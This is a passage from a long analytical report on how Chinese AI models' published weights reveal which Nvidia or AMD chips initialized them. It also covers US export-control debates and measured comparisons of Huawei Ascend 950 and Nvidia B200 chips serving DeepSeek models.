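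The newest models DePue could analyse from Alibaba, Tencent, Z.ai, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched the pattern of Nvidia's Hopper chips. For Z.ai, this is better evidence than its job ads, which described domestic chips only for a small image generator. Its large models apparently still began training on Nvidia hardware. DePue found no Nvidia pattern in Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which is consistent with Meituan having trained it on Chinese chips.

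As of mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs, and the public code came with data for only five sets of weights, which did not include V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, relays DePue's statement that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he did not name, had checked the results. DePue offered reviewers his scripts and test outputs on request. The V4-Flash result should be easy to check, since anyone can download the weights and rent a B300.

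### From initialization to training

A match identifies the chips that created the starting weights, but those chips may not have trained the model, because a lab can copy the starting weights to another cluster or change clusters partway through training. Fernholz nonetheless writes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that the labs trained their models on the restricted chips, though he adds that they may not have used Nvidia chips throughout. DePue uses "Blackwell-trained" as shorthand, but in his summary he describes Blackwell training as an inference that the match supports but does not prove.

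Inferring the training hardware from the starting weights is reasonable because training software usually creates them on the cluster that will do the training, and a lab with access to a large Blackwell cluster would have little reason to use it only for initialization. The inference is weaker for later stages, because post-training begins with existing weights and leaves no new pattern of this kind. DePue's result for V4 is therefore compatible with Huawei's statement that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of the training.

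Labs also build new models from old ones. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more post-training, in which case the six models come from five pre-training runs. Kimi K2.7-Code has weights from the Hopper period, but a small part of the model matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot presumably added that part later, on newer chips. Searching only the old weights would have missed the newer hardware.

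The weights contain no information about where the chips were or who owned them. A Chinese lab could have rented Blackwells in Malaysia, for example, so a match does not prove smuggling or any other breach of US law.

A Hopper match is even less informative about legality, because the H800, H100 SXM and H200 have the same number of streaming multiprocessors. The method cannot distinguish a lab that bought H800s legally from one that smuggled H100s.

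### AMD chips with the same pattern

Some AMD chips can produce the same pattern as a Blackwell. The MI300X accelerator has 304 compute units, AMD's counterpart to SMs. When DePue restricted a real MI300X to 148 and then 152 of these units, the chip arranged the starting weights just as a Blackwell would.

He told the vendors apart by a small difference in how their chips carry out one of the calculations. He found 377 surviving values in V4-Flash for which Nvidia and AMD chips produce different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none, so AMD chips did not initialize V4-Flash.

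The same test could not settle the matter for the other five models. DePue thinks AMD is very unlikely for those, since a lab would have had to configure a whole cluster in this odd way. His argument is strongest for MiniMax's M3, which matches 148 SMs. The other four match 152, exactly half of an MI300X, and splitting a chip in two is less odd, though Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* also sees little reason for a lab to do it. The United States restricts exports of the MI300X to China too, so labs that trained on AMD chips would still have had access to controlled hardware.

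### Models without a match

The method works only if the weights are public and some of their starting values survived training. DePue found no pattern in DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek could have initialized it on non-Nvidia chips, used different software, or removed the evidence, and it is impossible to tell which from the weights alone.

If DeepSeek did try to remove the signs of Blackwell chips from V4, as the US official who spoke to Reuters expected, it missed this pattern. Now that DePue has published the method, hiding the pattern should be easy, because a lab can create the starting weights on a CPU instead of a GPU. The lack of a match in a future model will therefore be weak evidence that the lab has stopped using Nvidia chips.

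### Estimates of the number of chips

DePue also estimated how many Blackwells each pre-training run needed. He calculated the total number of operations with the rule of thumb Cunningham used for LongCat, then divided by the number one chip could do in two to three months at 35% of its rated speed. This gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek V3, and DeepSeek disclosed that it used 2,048.

The result for V3 is encouraging, but DePue's estimates for the newer models involve more guesswork. His best estimate is 2,000 to 3,000 chips for Kimi K3, within a range of 1,000 to 8,000, and 2,000 to 2,500 for V4-Pro, within a range of 750 to 6,000. All of these figures assume that the chips that initialized a model also trained it. The Vanguard notes that DePue says he is not confident in them.

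Some news reports give higher numbers than DePue's report. Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* gives 4,500 chips for K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and about 12,000 for five runs together, while DePue's best estimates add up to between 6,600 and 9,250. Mahadik's *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* puts the cost of some clusters at $200 million to $300 million, while DePue's report puts the largest at $150 million to $200 million. Both assume $70,000 per chip, so the difference is in the number of chips. DePue revised the report on the day it came out, and the higher figures probably come from an earlier version.

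Cunningham separately estimated that a run of K3's size would take 50,000 GB300s about five days. That is equivalent to 2,800 to 4,200 chips working for two to three months, which overlaps with DePue's current estimate and is close to the older one, so it doesn't settle which of the two is better.

### Why the weights say nothing about serving

Serving a model does not change its parameters. An operator that converts them to INT8 for an Ascend 910C changes only its own copy, so the published file is the same whether the lab later serves the model on Huawei chips, Nvidia chips or both.

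Clues about which chips serve a model have to come from the model's answers. Chips round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips add in different orders, and over many layers these small differences can change which token the model outputs. Ríos and colleagues say the differences can be enough to identify the serving hardware from a model's outputs.

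Software differences make it harder to identify hardware from a model's results. Ríos and colleagues cite a test by Epoch AI in which the accuracy of Z.ai's GLM-4.6 on a set of hard science questions ranged from about 0% to 85%, depending on which company served it. The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so a score near zero is worse than guessing and points to a faulty set-up rather than rounding. An investigator would have to run the same model with the same software on each candidate chip before attributing a difference to the hardware, but companies seldom disclose their serving software.

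## Three views of what the split does to export controls

On its earnings call in November 2026, Tencent said the new US rule on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad would spare its cloud business but slow the training of its next model. Its president, Martin Lau, also expected the rule to speed up Chinese chip development, as The Straits Times reports.

Arguments about the split tend to rest on one of these effects. Some people think the split weakens the controls, because Chinese chips run the trained models and free scarce Nvidia chips for training. Others think the controls still limit Chinese labs, because the best models depend on foreign chips and the labs are short of computing power overall. Nvidia and some of its allies in Washington think the controls are helping a rival industry grow. These views are compatible, partly because they concern different periods. For example,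 a rule can delay next year's models and still help Huawei sell better chips in 2030.

### Freeing Nvidia chips for training

In November 2023, a month after Washington blocked sales of the H800 to China, Lau told analysts that Tencent would try to "offload a lot of the inference capability to lower-performance chips" and keep most of its better ones for training, according to Reuters' *Tencent says has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but seeking to buy domestic*. The company's remarks in 2026 suggest that it has since carried out this plan, at least in its cloud business.

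The split weakens the controls only if Chinese chips serve models well enough to be worth using. Chen Jing, a vice president of China's Technology and Strategy Research Institute, says Ascend and Cambricon chips can already handle many inference tasks, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026). Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) treats the cloud company SiliconFlow's use of Ascend chips to run DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 as proof that domestic chips had become good enough. This is weaker evidence than the paper claims, because a model can run on a chip and still be too slow or expensive to sell. DeepSeek's use of Ascend 950s for live V4.1-Flash traffic is much better evidence.

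Moving inference to Chinese chips also frees few of a lab's other chips unless inference takes up a good part of them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) quotes Li Guojie of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who predicted in February 2025 that inference would become the main use of computing power, because far more equipment does inference than training. If he is right, the share of a lab's work that can move to Chinese chips will grow.

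The benefit also depends on which Nvidia chips the lab frees. Moonshot serves Kimi K3 largely on H20s, which have far less computing power than H100s. Replacing them with Ascends would free H20s, which are poor chips for pre-training. The plan works best for a lab that would otherwise serve its models on Blackwells.

### A lab with two kinds of chips

Suppose a lab has 4,000 Blackwells and 16,000 Ascends, and serving its users takes as much work as 4,000 Blackwells can do. Suppose also that one Blackwell does the work of four Ascends in inference and nine in training, which is within Cunningham's estimates of three to five for inference and eight to ten for training. The number of Ascends matches DeepSeek's reported allocation. The number of Blackwells is made up, though it is not far from DePue's estimates of the clusters that trained recent Chinese models.

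The lab can meet that demand in several ways, which leave very different amounts of training capacity. The last column shows the results if an Ascend were also worth a quarter of a Blackwell in training.

| Assignment | Serving capacity, in Blackwells | Left for training, in Blackwells | Left for training if both ratios were a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascends serve, Blackwells train | 16,000 ÷ 4 = 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
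| Half of each fleet does each job | 2,000 + 8,000 ÷ 4 = 4,000 | 2,000 + 8,000 ÷ 9 ≈ 2,890 | 2,000 + 8,000 ÷ 4 = 4,000 |
| Blackwells serve, Ascends train | 4,000 | 16,000 ÷ 9 ≈ 1,780 | 16,000 ÷ 4 = 4,000 |

With the same chips and the same users, the lab has over twice as much training capacity if it serves on the Ascends instead of the Blackwells. When it moves one Blackwell from serving to training, four Ascends have to replace it. Those four were doing 4/9 of a Blackwell's worth of training, so the net gain is 5/9 of a Blackwell. Moving 4,000 Blackwells this way adds about 2,220 Blackwells' worth of training capacity.

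Economists call this comparative advantage. A Blackwell beats an Ascend at both jobs, but the Ascend is less far behind at inference, so the lab gains most by using it there. If an Ascend is worth *i* Blackwells in inference and *t* in training, each swap gains 1 − *t*/*i* Blackwells of training. With *t* = 1/9 and *i* = 1/4, that is 5/9. The gain is zero when the two ratios are equal, however good or bad the chip is. If an Ascend were worth a ninth of a Blackwell at both jobs, for example, the lab would have about 1,780 Blackwells' worth of training capacity left however it divided the work.

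The even division would probably be less useful in practice than it looks in the table. The lab couldn't easily combine chips from different vendors in one training run, so it would have two smaller clusters instead of one with the power of 2,890 Blackwells.

Without Ascends, this lab would need all 4,000 Blackwells for serving, leaving none for training unless it turned users away. Buying Ascends therefore helps its training as much as buying 4,000 more Blackwells would. Cunningham reaches a similar conclusion about the controls, though he doesn't limit it to serving. He thinks the controls can slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how labs design models and clusters "rather than determine whether those models can be built".

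Once the Ascends do all the serving, the lab has no more Blackwells to free for training. Each additional Ascend then adds at most a ninth of a Blackwell to its training capacity, so doubling that capacity would take 4,000 more Blackwells or at least 36,000 more Ascends.

### Why the controls may still bind

Tencent's account of how the restrictions affect it has changed. In 2023, Lau said that the company had enough Nvidia chips for "at least a couple more generations" of its Hunyuan model, but that the restrictions would hurt its cloud business. In Tencent's 2026 account, the cloud business was safe but the next model was at risk. This is roughly what one would expect if domestic chips had taken over much of the serving but the stock of good training chips had not kept up.

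People who think the controls still constrain Chinese labs usually point first to pre-training. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei* cites two people in the chip industry who said in May 2026 that DeepSeek had still relied on Nvidia chips to train V4. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, says Chinese companies have coped by mixing older Nvidia chips with domestic ones. Pak (2026) writes in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* that this mix is not enough for cutting-edge labs, which have been renting the latest chips abroad.

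DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, which may test the claim that frontier pre-training needs foreign chips. If the company can do most of the training on Huawei chips, that claim will be hard to defend, though pre-training could still cost more on Chinese chips.

The case also rests on Chinese labs lacking computing power of every kind. Since mid-November 2026 DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* cites people familiar with the matter who say DeepSeek was moving capacity to training. Moonshot apologised in October for limiting use of Kimi K3.1-Pro. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said shortages had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year.

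If users of the lab with 4,000 Blackwells came to need the work of 5,000, its Ascends could still do the work of only 4,000. The lab would then have to move 1,000 Blackwells, a quarter of its training capacity, from training to serving, or let some users wait. DeepSeek seems to have chosen to let its users wait. The controls still constrain a lab in that position, even if it serves entirely on Chinese chips.

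American Compass, a conservative think tank that favours the controls, argues that recent models do more computation for each task during inference, so a country with more and better chips can do more with the same model. It cites analysts' estimates that the controls have helped the United States build a fivefold lead in total computing capacity. If most demand will be for serving, as Li predicted, a lack of chips for serving could hurt China as much as a lack of chips for training.

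Gregory Allen makes the fullest version of the case in a March 2025 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He disputed the idea that DeepSeek's success showed the controls had failed. He thought that success partly reflected the delay in blocking the H800, and that it didn't show chips had stopped mattering. When DeepSeek's app took off in January 2025, the service suffered outages and the company stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a lack of computing capacity was far more likely.

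Allen also did not think that efficient models cancelled out the advantage in chips. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan described Chinese companies turning to engineering solutions, such as mixture-of-experts models, to make up for having less computing power. Allen argued that DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American labs can use them on much larger fleets of chips. Labs also tend to use the computing power they save to build better models, so greater efficiency doesn't reduce the number of chips they want.

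Allen also thinks that without the controls China might already have been ahead in AI, given its researchers and its spending on data centres. Nvidia could not make enough chips for everyone, so any it sold to China would also have come out of other customers' orders, mostly American ones. This argument is hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, but complaints from the people they affect provide some indirect evidence. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Lau told investors on the November call that the latest rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Executives may complain in the hope of getting the rules relaxed, but they have little reason to tell their own shareholders about a delay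 they don't expect.

In 2025 Allen also named two conditions for the controls to succeed. The United States had to prevent large-scale smuggling and stop Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia. He expected both to be very difficult. By late 2026 neither condition fully held. Chinese labs had obtained Blackwells through smuggling or overseas rental, and Ascends had become a viable alternative for serving some large models, though probably not for training the largest.

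Even so, Allen expected most of the benefit to come later, as each new generation of models needed ten or a hundred times more computing power. Some Chinese analysts also expect the gap in the best models to last. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times that it "could persist for quite some time", though he thought China could match or beat the United States at making AI cheap and widely available.

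### Paying for a rival

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that the controls help Huawei. He repeated the argument to a congressional panel on December 1, 2026, saying that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*). Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei* quotes him as saying that restrictions on US suppliers can give Huawei "a protected home market to build scale" and develop standards that compete with American ones.

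The argument is that Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips buy domestic ones they would otherwise have rejected. Those sales pay for the next generation of chips, and Huawei's engineers learn what to fix from customers' problems. The better chips then attract customers who could have bought from Nvidia, first in China and later abroad.

The split helps Huawei at the beginning of this process. Labs can buy Ascends for serving, where the chips are less far behind, and Huawei can earn money from those sales while it works on training. If it had to match Nvidia at pre-training before anyone would buy an Ascend, it could wait a long time for customers.

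There is good evidence for the demand. In May 2025, Huang called the controls "a failure" and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, according to Today Headline's *David Sacks says overly strict US export controls may backfire*. After the November 2026 rule, Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that Chinese chipmakers now "have the whole Chinese market". Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers.

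There is also some evidence of the engineering benefits. Hugging Face points out that DeepSeek described the FP8 format of its 2025 model V3.1 as meant for the next generation of domestic chips, and Huawei's 950 series now handles FP8 directly. DeepSeek has also told chipmakers in its papers how to change their products to suit its models. In the New York Times article that The Business Times carried, Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, described this as "calling out into the void to Huawei and other companies". Chips take years to design, so Huawei had probably planned FP8 support well before V3.1 came out, and DeepSeek's request may not have caused it. But the two companies were clearly working towards the same format.

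The step from the Chinese market to the rest of the world is less certain. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warned in June 2025 that Americans would one day be kicking themselves because "all of a sudden, Huawei is everywhere". He estimated that China was one and a half to two years behind in chip design, and thought Huawei would start exporting before it had caught up. Huang is often grouped with him as an opponent of strict controls, but Sacks was objecting to limits on sales to other countries. He said in the same interview that the leading American chips "should not go to China", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*.

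Huang doesn't want to abolish the controls either. He told Congress that national security must set boundaries and that America should get the most advanced chips first. He disagrees with supporters of the controls mostly about older or weaker chips such as the H200. Those chips matter for the split because a Chinese company would probably use many of them for serving, where they would compete directly with Ascends.

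Nvidia has a financial interest in selling to China, and Huang sometimes pushes the argument too far. He said in 2026 that China already had "all the chips they need" and that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. Huawei may well be flourishing, but The Straits Times says DeepSeek limits its users and waits more than a year for new chips, so at least one Chinese lab doesn't have all the chips it needs.

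### Whether Beijing would have backed Huawei anyway

Critics of Huang's argument say China would be building its own chip industry whatever Washington did. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that the Chinese were determined to develop their chip industry "one way or another" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). He argued that this would take them many years and that sales of American chips would only give them a boost in the meantime. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it also has a commercial interest. The Hindustan Times article quotes Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a commission that advises Congress on China, as saying that "the Chinese have decided the course of action here".

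*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen's December 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, recounts the history of Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, about a year before Nvidia sold a chip made with the same generation of manufacturing technology. The Chinese government had ordered its agencies and many state-owned companies to replace all foreign technology within three years, so Huawei could already expect a protected market. Then in 2020 the Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its chips, and Huawei could not meet demand. In this case, controls held back the Ascend line, which Huang now says they are helping.

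China also did very well in industries that the United States did not put under export controls. It dominates the production of solar cells and of the machines that make them. Tesla trained Chinese suppliers that now also sell to Tesla's competitors. A Bernstein Research review that Allen cites found that China's progress in different parts of the chip industry depended on how complex the technology and the market were, not on how strictly the United States controlled each part.

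Allen accepts that controls made Chinese leaders want self-sufficiency more, especially after Washington's action against the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018. But he argues that this doesn't necessarily mean they will achieve it sooner. One of his examples is the chipmaker Yangtze Memory. In 2019 it had more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, working to remove American technology from its factories, though no significant US controls applied to it yet. The example can also support Huang, because Yangtze Memory acted out of fear of future controls. Its effort is hardly evidence of what Chinese companies would have done if Washington had never used controls.

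Beijing's treatment of the H200 is more awkward for Huang, because for most of 2026 the Chinese government itself was protecting Huawei's market. Around the start of the year the Trump administration let Nvidia sell the chip to Chinese customers, which should have weakened that protection. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told senators in the spring that none had yet gone to China, and Nvidia said in August that the Chinese government was restricting sales. According to The Straits Times, Reuters reported in November that Beijing was holding up about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chip to China.

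This doesn't show what Beijing would have done in 2022, when Chinese chips were much worse and Chinese companies had fewer alternatives. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University suggests that officials may be less willing to disturb the push for self-reliance now that Chinese chips are improving. If so, years of controls could have helped make Beijing confident enough to turn Nvidia away.

Private companies' behaviour gives Huang better support. Triolo says Chinese developers still tell him they prefer Nvidia chips, and the three big internet companies reconsidered their 2027 budgets only after the November rule. Without the controls, they would probably have bought far fewer Ascends, leaving Huawei with less money and fewer demanding customers. Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, told AFP that the latest restrictions were "a huge boost" that made everyone more determined to switch, The Straits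 Times reports.

Hugging Face goes further and calls the 2022 controls a catalyst, arguing that Chinese chip production grew as the controls tightened. But demand for AI chips grew everywhere in those years, and Hugging Face's timeline shows use of Ascend, Cambricon and Kunlun chips rising sharply after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. That success gave Chinese cloud companies a popular model to serve, which would have increased demand for chips under any export policy.

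The controls therefore probably hastened the switch to domestic chips but did not cause Beijing's decision to build them. How much they hastened it depends on the type of control. Limits on chip sales push customers towards Huawei, while limits on chipmaking machines make it harder for Huawei's suppliers to fill the orders. Dan Kim of the research firm TechInsights, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that controls had constrained China's output of advanced chips and pushed its companies to innovate. Huang's argument about a protected market supports selling chips, but not the machines that make them. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, told senators in June 2026 that controls on those machines were crucial.

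### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is over numbers assumed in the example of the lab with two kinds of chips. One is an Ascend's performance relative to a Blackwell's when serving a model. If it were an eighth instead of a quarter, 16,000 Ascends would cover only half of the serving, and half the Blackwells would have to do the rest. Fewer labs would then choose Ascends for serving, which would also weaken Huang's case.

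The lab's gain also leaves out the work of moving its models from Nvidia's software to Huawei's. If engineers need months to move each new model, some of the gain disappears. If they need only days, labs can move more work to Chinese chips and depend less on Nvidia.

It is also unclear whether the ratio for training will stay so much worse than the ratio for inference. If Huawei closes that gap, labs will have no reason to split the work, and the case for the controls will lose its main support. Reinforcement learning complicates this because it is a form of training that consists mostly of running the model. The more of that work Ascends can do, the fewer Blackwells a lab needs for training.

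However well a single Ascend performs, Huawei and its suppliers have to make enough of them for every lab that wants to serve models this way, and Chinese companies are already competing for the existing supply. The lab also needed its 4,000 Blackwells. Whether it can buy or rent them, and whether Washington treats a chip used for inference differently from the same chip used for training, depends on how the US rules are written and enforced.

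## How close Chinese chips come to Nvidia's when serving a model

The lab in the earlier example could move all its serving to Ascends because four of them did the work of one Blackwell. That ratio comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Cunningham's calculations broadly supported it, but for most of 2026 there was little measured data to check it against. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek released some measured data along with its serving software, DeepInfer.

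### Two hours of live traffic

The data cover live V4.1-Flash traffic between 4 and 6 p.m. that day, on a Huawei machine with Ascend 950DTs and on an unnamed "competitor". Most of the figures are from HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* and Zhao's (2026) *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*. The prefill speeds are from TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Competitor | Competitor's advantage |
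|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 1.4 times |
| Output speed for each user (tokens a second) | 138 | 239 | 1.7 times |
| Prefill speed per card (new tokens a second) | 26,030 | 77,740 | 3.0 times |
| Revenue per card-hour (yuan) | 117.9 | 318.1 | 2.7 times |

The competitor is almost certainly a Blackwell. DeepInfer runs only on Blackwells and Ascend 950s, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*, and Zhao thinks the chip was a B200 or GB200. The comparisons below use the B200's specifications.

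The average prompt had about 98,000 tokens, but the KV cache already held 97.2% of them, so the chips processed only about 2,700 new tokens per prompt. When DeepSeek served V3 on H800s, the cached share was 56.3%. The higher share probably comes from AI agents, which send the whole history of a task back to the model at every step.

DeepSeek calculated the revenue from its off-peak prices and an assumed load of 80%, as the commentator 大G看科技 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*. The two hours fell in DeepSeek's peak period, when prices are double, so the same traffic would have been worth about 236 yuan per Ascend. This doesn't affect the ratio, because both columns use the same prices. The revenue figures are therefore best read as a measure of how much work each chip did, with each kind of token weighted by its price, and not as profits.

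Customers pay 1 yuan per million new input tokens and 0.02 yuan per million cached ones. At those prices, the 2.8% of input tokens that are new bring in 59% of the input revenue. 大G看科技 applies that share to the whole 118 yuan, which can't be right, since customers also pay for output.

The absolute figures depend heavily on their assumptions. In October, when DeepSeek had tested DeepInfer only on Nvidia chips, it reported revenue of $38 per GPU-hour, according to ServerNews. The competitor's December figure of 318 yuan is about $47.

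### Arithmetic and memory limits

A chip working through a batch has to do a certain number of operations and read a certain number of bytes from memory. It can do both at once, so to a first approximation the slower of the two sets the pace:

time per step = max(operations ÷ arithmetic speed, bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth)

Nvidia's B200 does 4,500 trillion FP8 operations a second (TFLOPS) and reads memory at 8 TB/s. Huawei's 950DT reads memory at 4 TB/s, but published figures for its FP8 speed differ. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an analysis on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, uses 804 TFLOPS, while TecnoAndroid uses 1,034.

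The speed of Huawei's 950DT depends on the version. Lockwood lists versions with 28, 32 and 36 matrix cores, and the largest runs at 1,034 TFLOPS. Huawei gives 6.43 PFLOPS for its eight-chip Atlas 650E server, or 804 TFLOPS per chip. Its product page for the 64-chip Atlas 950 cabinet gives 58.8 PFLOPS, or 919 TFLOPS per chip. If the server uses the 28-core version and the cabinet the 32-core one, all three figures work out to about 28.7 TFLOPS per core.

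DeepSeek's chips were probably the 28-core version of the Ascend 950. Zhao reports that DeepSeek's attention kernel reaches 425 TFLOPS on an Ascend 950 in prefill, and that a November update raised the share of the chip's arithmetic capacity that the kernel uses to 98.5%. This implies a peak of about 431 TFLOPS, which is closest to the 28-core version's 16-bit rating of 425. The larger versions are rated at 486 and 547.

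The B200 runs at 804 TFLOPS, 5.6 times the Ascend's arithmetic speed, but has only twice the Ascend's memory bandwidth. In the time it takes to read one byte, the Ascend can do 201 operations and the B200 can do 563. The B200's lead therefore depends on how many operations the workload needs for each byte read.

| Operations per byte read | What limits the Ascend | What limits the B200 | B200's advantage |
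|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Memory | Memory | 2.0 times |
| 270 | Arithmetic | Memory | 2.7 times |
| 400 | Arithmetic | Memory | 4.0 times |
| 600 | Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 5.6 times |

When a workload needs between 201 and 563 operations per byte of memory traffic, the Ascend is limited by its arithmetic speed and the B200 by its memory bandwidth. The measured 2.7-fold gap would correspond to about 270 operations per byte.

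This can't be the whole explanation, because the figure of 2.7 combines prefill and decode. Arithmetic usually limits prefill, so the model suggests that the B200 should lead by close to 5.6 times in that stage, but in the live data it led by 3.0 times. The lead is even smaller in DeepSeek's test curves, which TMTPost analyses. As the batch grew from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens per card, prefill speed rose from 29,900 to 31,900 tokens a second on the Ascend and from 79,500 to 87,500 on the B200, so the Ascend stayed at about 37% of the B200's speed.

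This is probably because the B200 falls further short of its peak than the Ascend does. Zhao reports that DeepSeek's attention kernel reaches 1,350 TFLOPS on a B200 in prefill. If the kernel uses 16-bit numbers, as the Ascend figures suggest, that is about 60% of the B200's peak of roughly 2,250. The Ascend version runs at nearly its chip's peak, so the B200 is 3.2 times as fast in this kernel rather than 5.6 times. In decode, the B200 reaches 1,024 TFLOPS and the Ascend 372, a ratio of 2.8.

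TMTPost finds another reason in DeepSeek's deployment notes. For prefill, DeepSeek splits the model across as few chips as memory allows, usually two to eight, because it values quick answers and little communication between chips more than using every arithmetic unit. A chip with arithmetic capacity to spare therefore leaves more of it unused.

### How the gap grows with the number of users

In decode, the gap depends on how many users each card serves at once. DeepSeek tested this on both chips with contexts of about 130,000 tokens and the model's experts spread across 64 cards. It published the results only as curves, so the first three columns are approximate values read off the charts in the TMTPost analysis. The last two columns, calculated from the first three, give each user's average wait between tokens.

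| Users per card | Ascend 950DT (tokens/s per card) | B200 (tokens/s per card) | Ascend as share of B200 | Wait per token, Ascend | Wait per token, B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% | 3.0 ms | 2.8 ms |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% | 3.4 ms | 2.9 ms |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% | 4.7 ms | 3.0 ms |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% | 7.6 ms | 3.6 ms |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% | 14.0 ms | 5.4 ms |
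| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% | 25.9 ms | 9.3 ms |

The limit model can't explain the top of this table. Under that model, the B200 should always be at least twice as fast, since it has twice the memory bandwidth and more than five times the arithmetic speed, yet with eight users the chips are almost level. Something else must take up most of the time when there is little work, probably passing messages among 64 cards and starting each kernel, which a faster chip doesn't speed up much. On both chips, the wait never falls much below 3 ms.

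As the number of users grows, that fixed time matters less and the hardware matters more. Going from 128 to 256 users adds 11.9 ms to the wait on the Ascend and 3.9 ms on the B200. If that ratio held as more users were added, the Ascend would level off at about a third of the B200's speed, well above the 18% expected from its arithmetic speed.

A card serving eight users earns very little, so the 93% figure has hardly any commercial meaning. TMTPost estimates the load in DeepSeek's live service by matching the reported 138 tokens a second to the curves. The result is around 64 users per Ascend card, where the chips reach 47% of the B200's performance.

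But that comparison assumes that the competitor also had 64 users per card. On the same curves, a B200 with 64 users gives each of them 280 tokens a second. The competitor gave each user 239, so it was probably serving more users per card. Interpolating between the points on the curves gives about 85 users per B200 and 60 per Ascend. The B200 would then be producing about 20,500 tokens a second, about 2.5 times the Ascend's 8,300. The revenue gap of 2.7 lies between this and the prefill gap of 3.0, as expected if revenue depends on both.

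Even this comparison somewhat favors the Ascend, because the B200's users also got their answers 1.7 times faster. If the B200 slowed to 138 tokens a second per user, it could serve about 190 users and produce some 26,000 tokens a second, 3.2 times as many as the Ascend. TecnoAndroid also compares the chips at equal speed and finds that the Ascend delivers about 30% of a GB200's decode output.

### Spreading experts over 64 cards

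These results depend on how DeepSeek divides up the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, a chip must read an expert's weights whenever any token in the batch needs that expert. If only a few tokens use each expert, the chip spends much of its time fetching weights and does little arithmetic.

Suppose a layer has 384 experts, as in DeepSeek's tests, and each token goes to six of them. Each card serves 64 users, and each user needs one token per step. If eight cards share the experts, each card holds 48 of them, and each expert receives an average of 8 tokens per step. If 64 cards share them, each card holds 6, and each expert receives an average of 64 tokens because it serves users from all 64 cards. Each card processes an average of 384 token visits to experts either way, but with 64 cards it reads the weights of 6 experts instead of 48, so reading expert weights takes an eighth of the memory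 traffic.

DeepSeek tested spreading a model's experts across more cards and found that 64 cards beat eight at every load, according to TMTPost. DeepSeek says that spreading the experts raises the number of operations per byte read, but that once memory bandwidth is no longer the bottleneck, further spreading only adds communication and synchronisation. In the limit model, memory bandwidth stops being the bottleneck at about 200 operations per byte on the Ascend and about 560 on the B200. Between those two figures, further spreading therefore helps only the B200. Spreading the experts also doesn't reduce the reading of KV caches.

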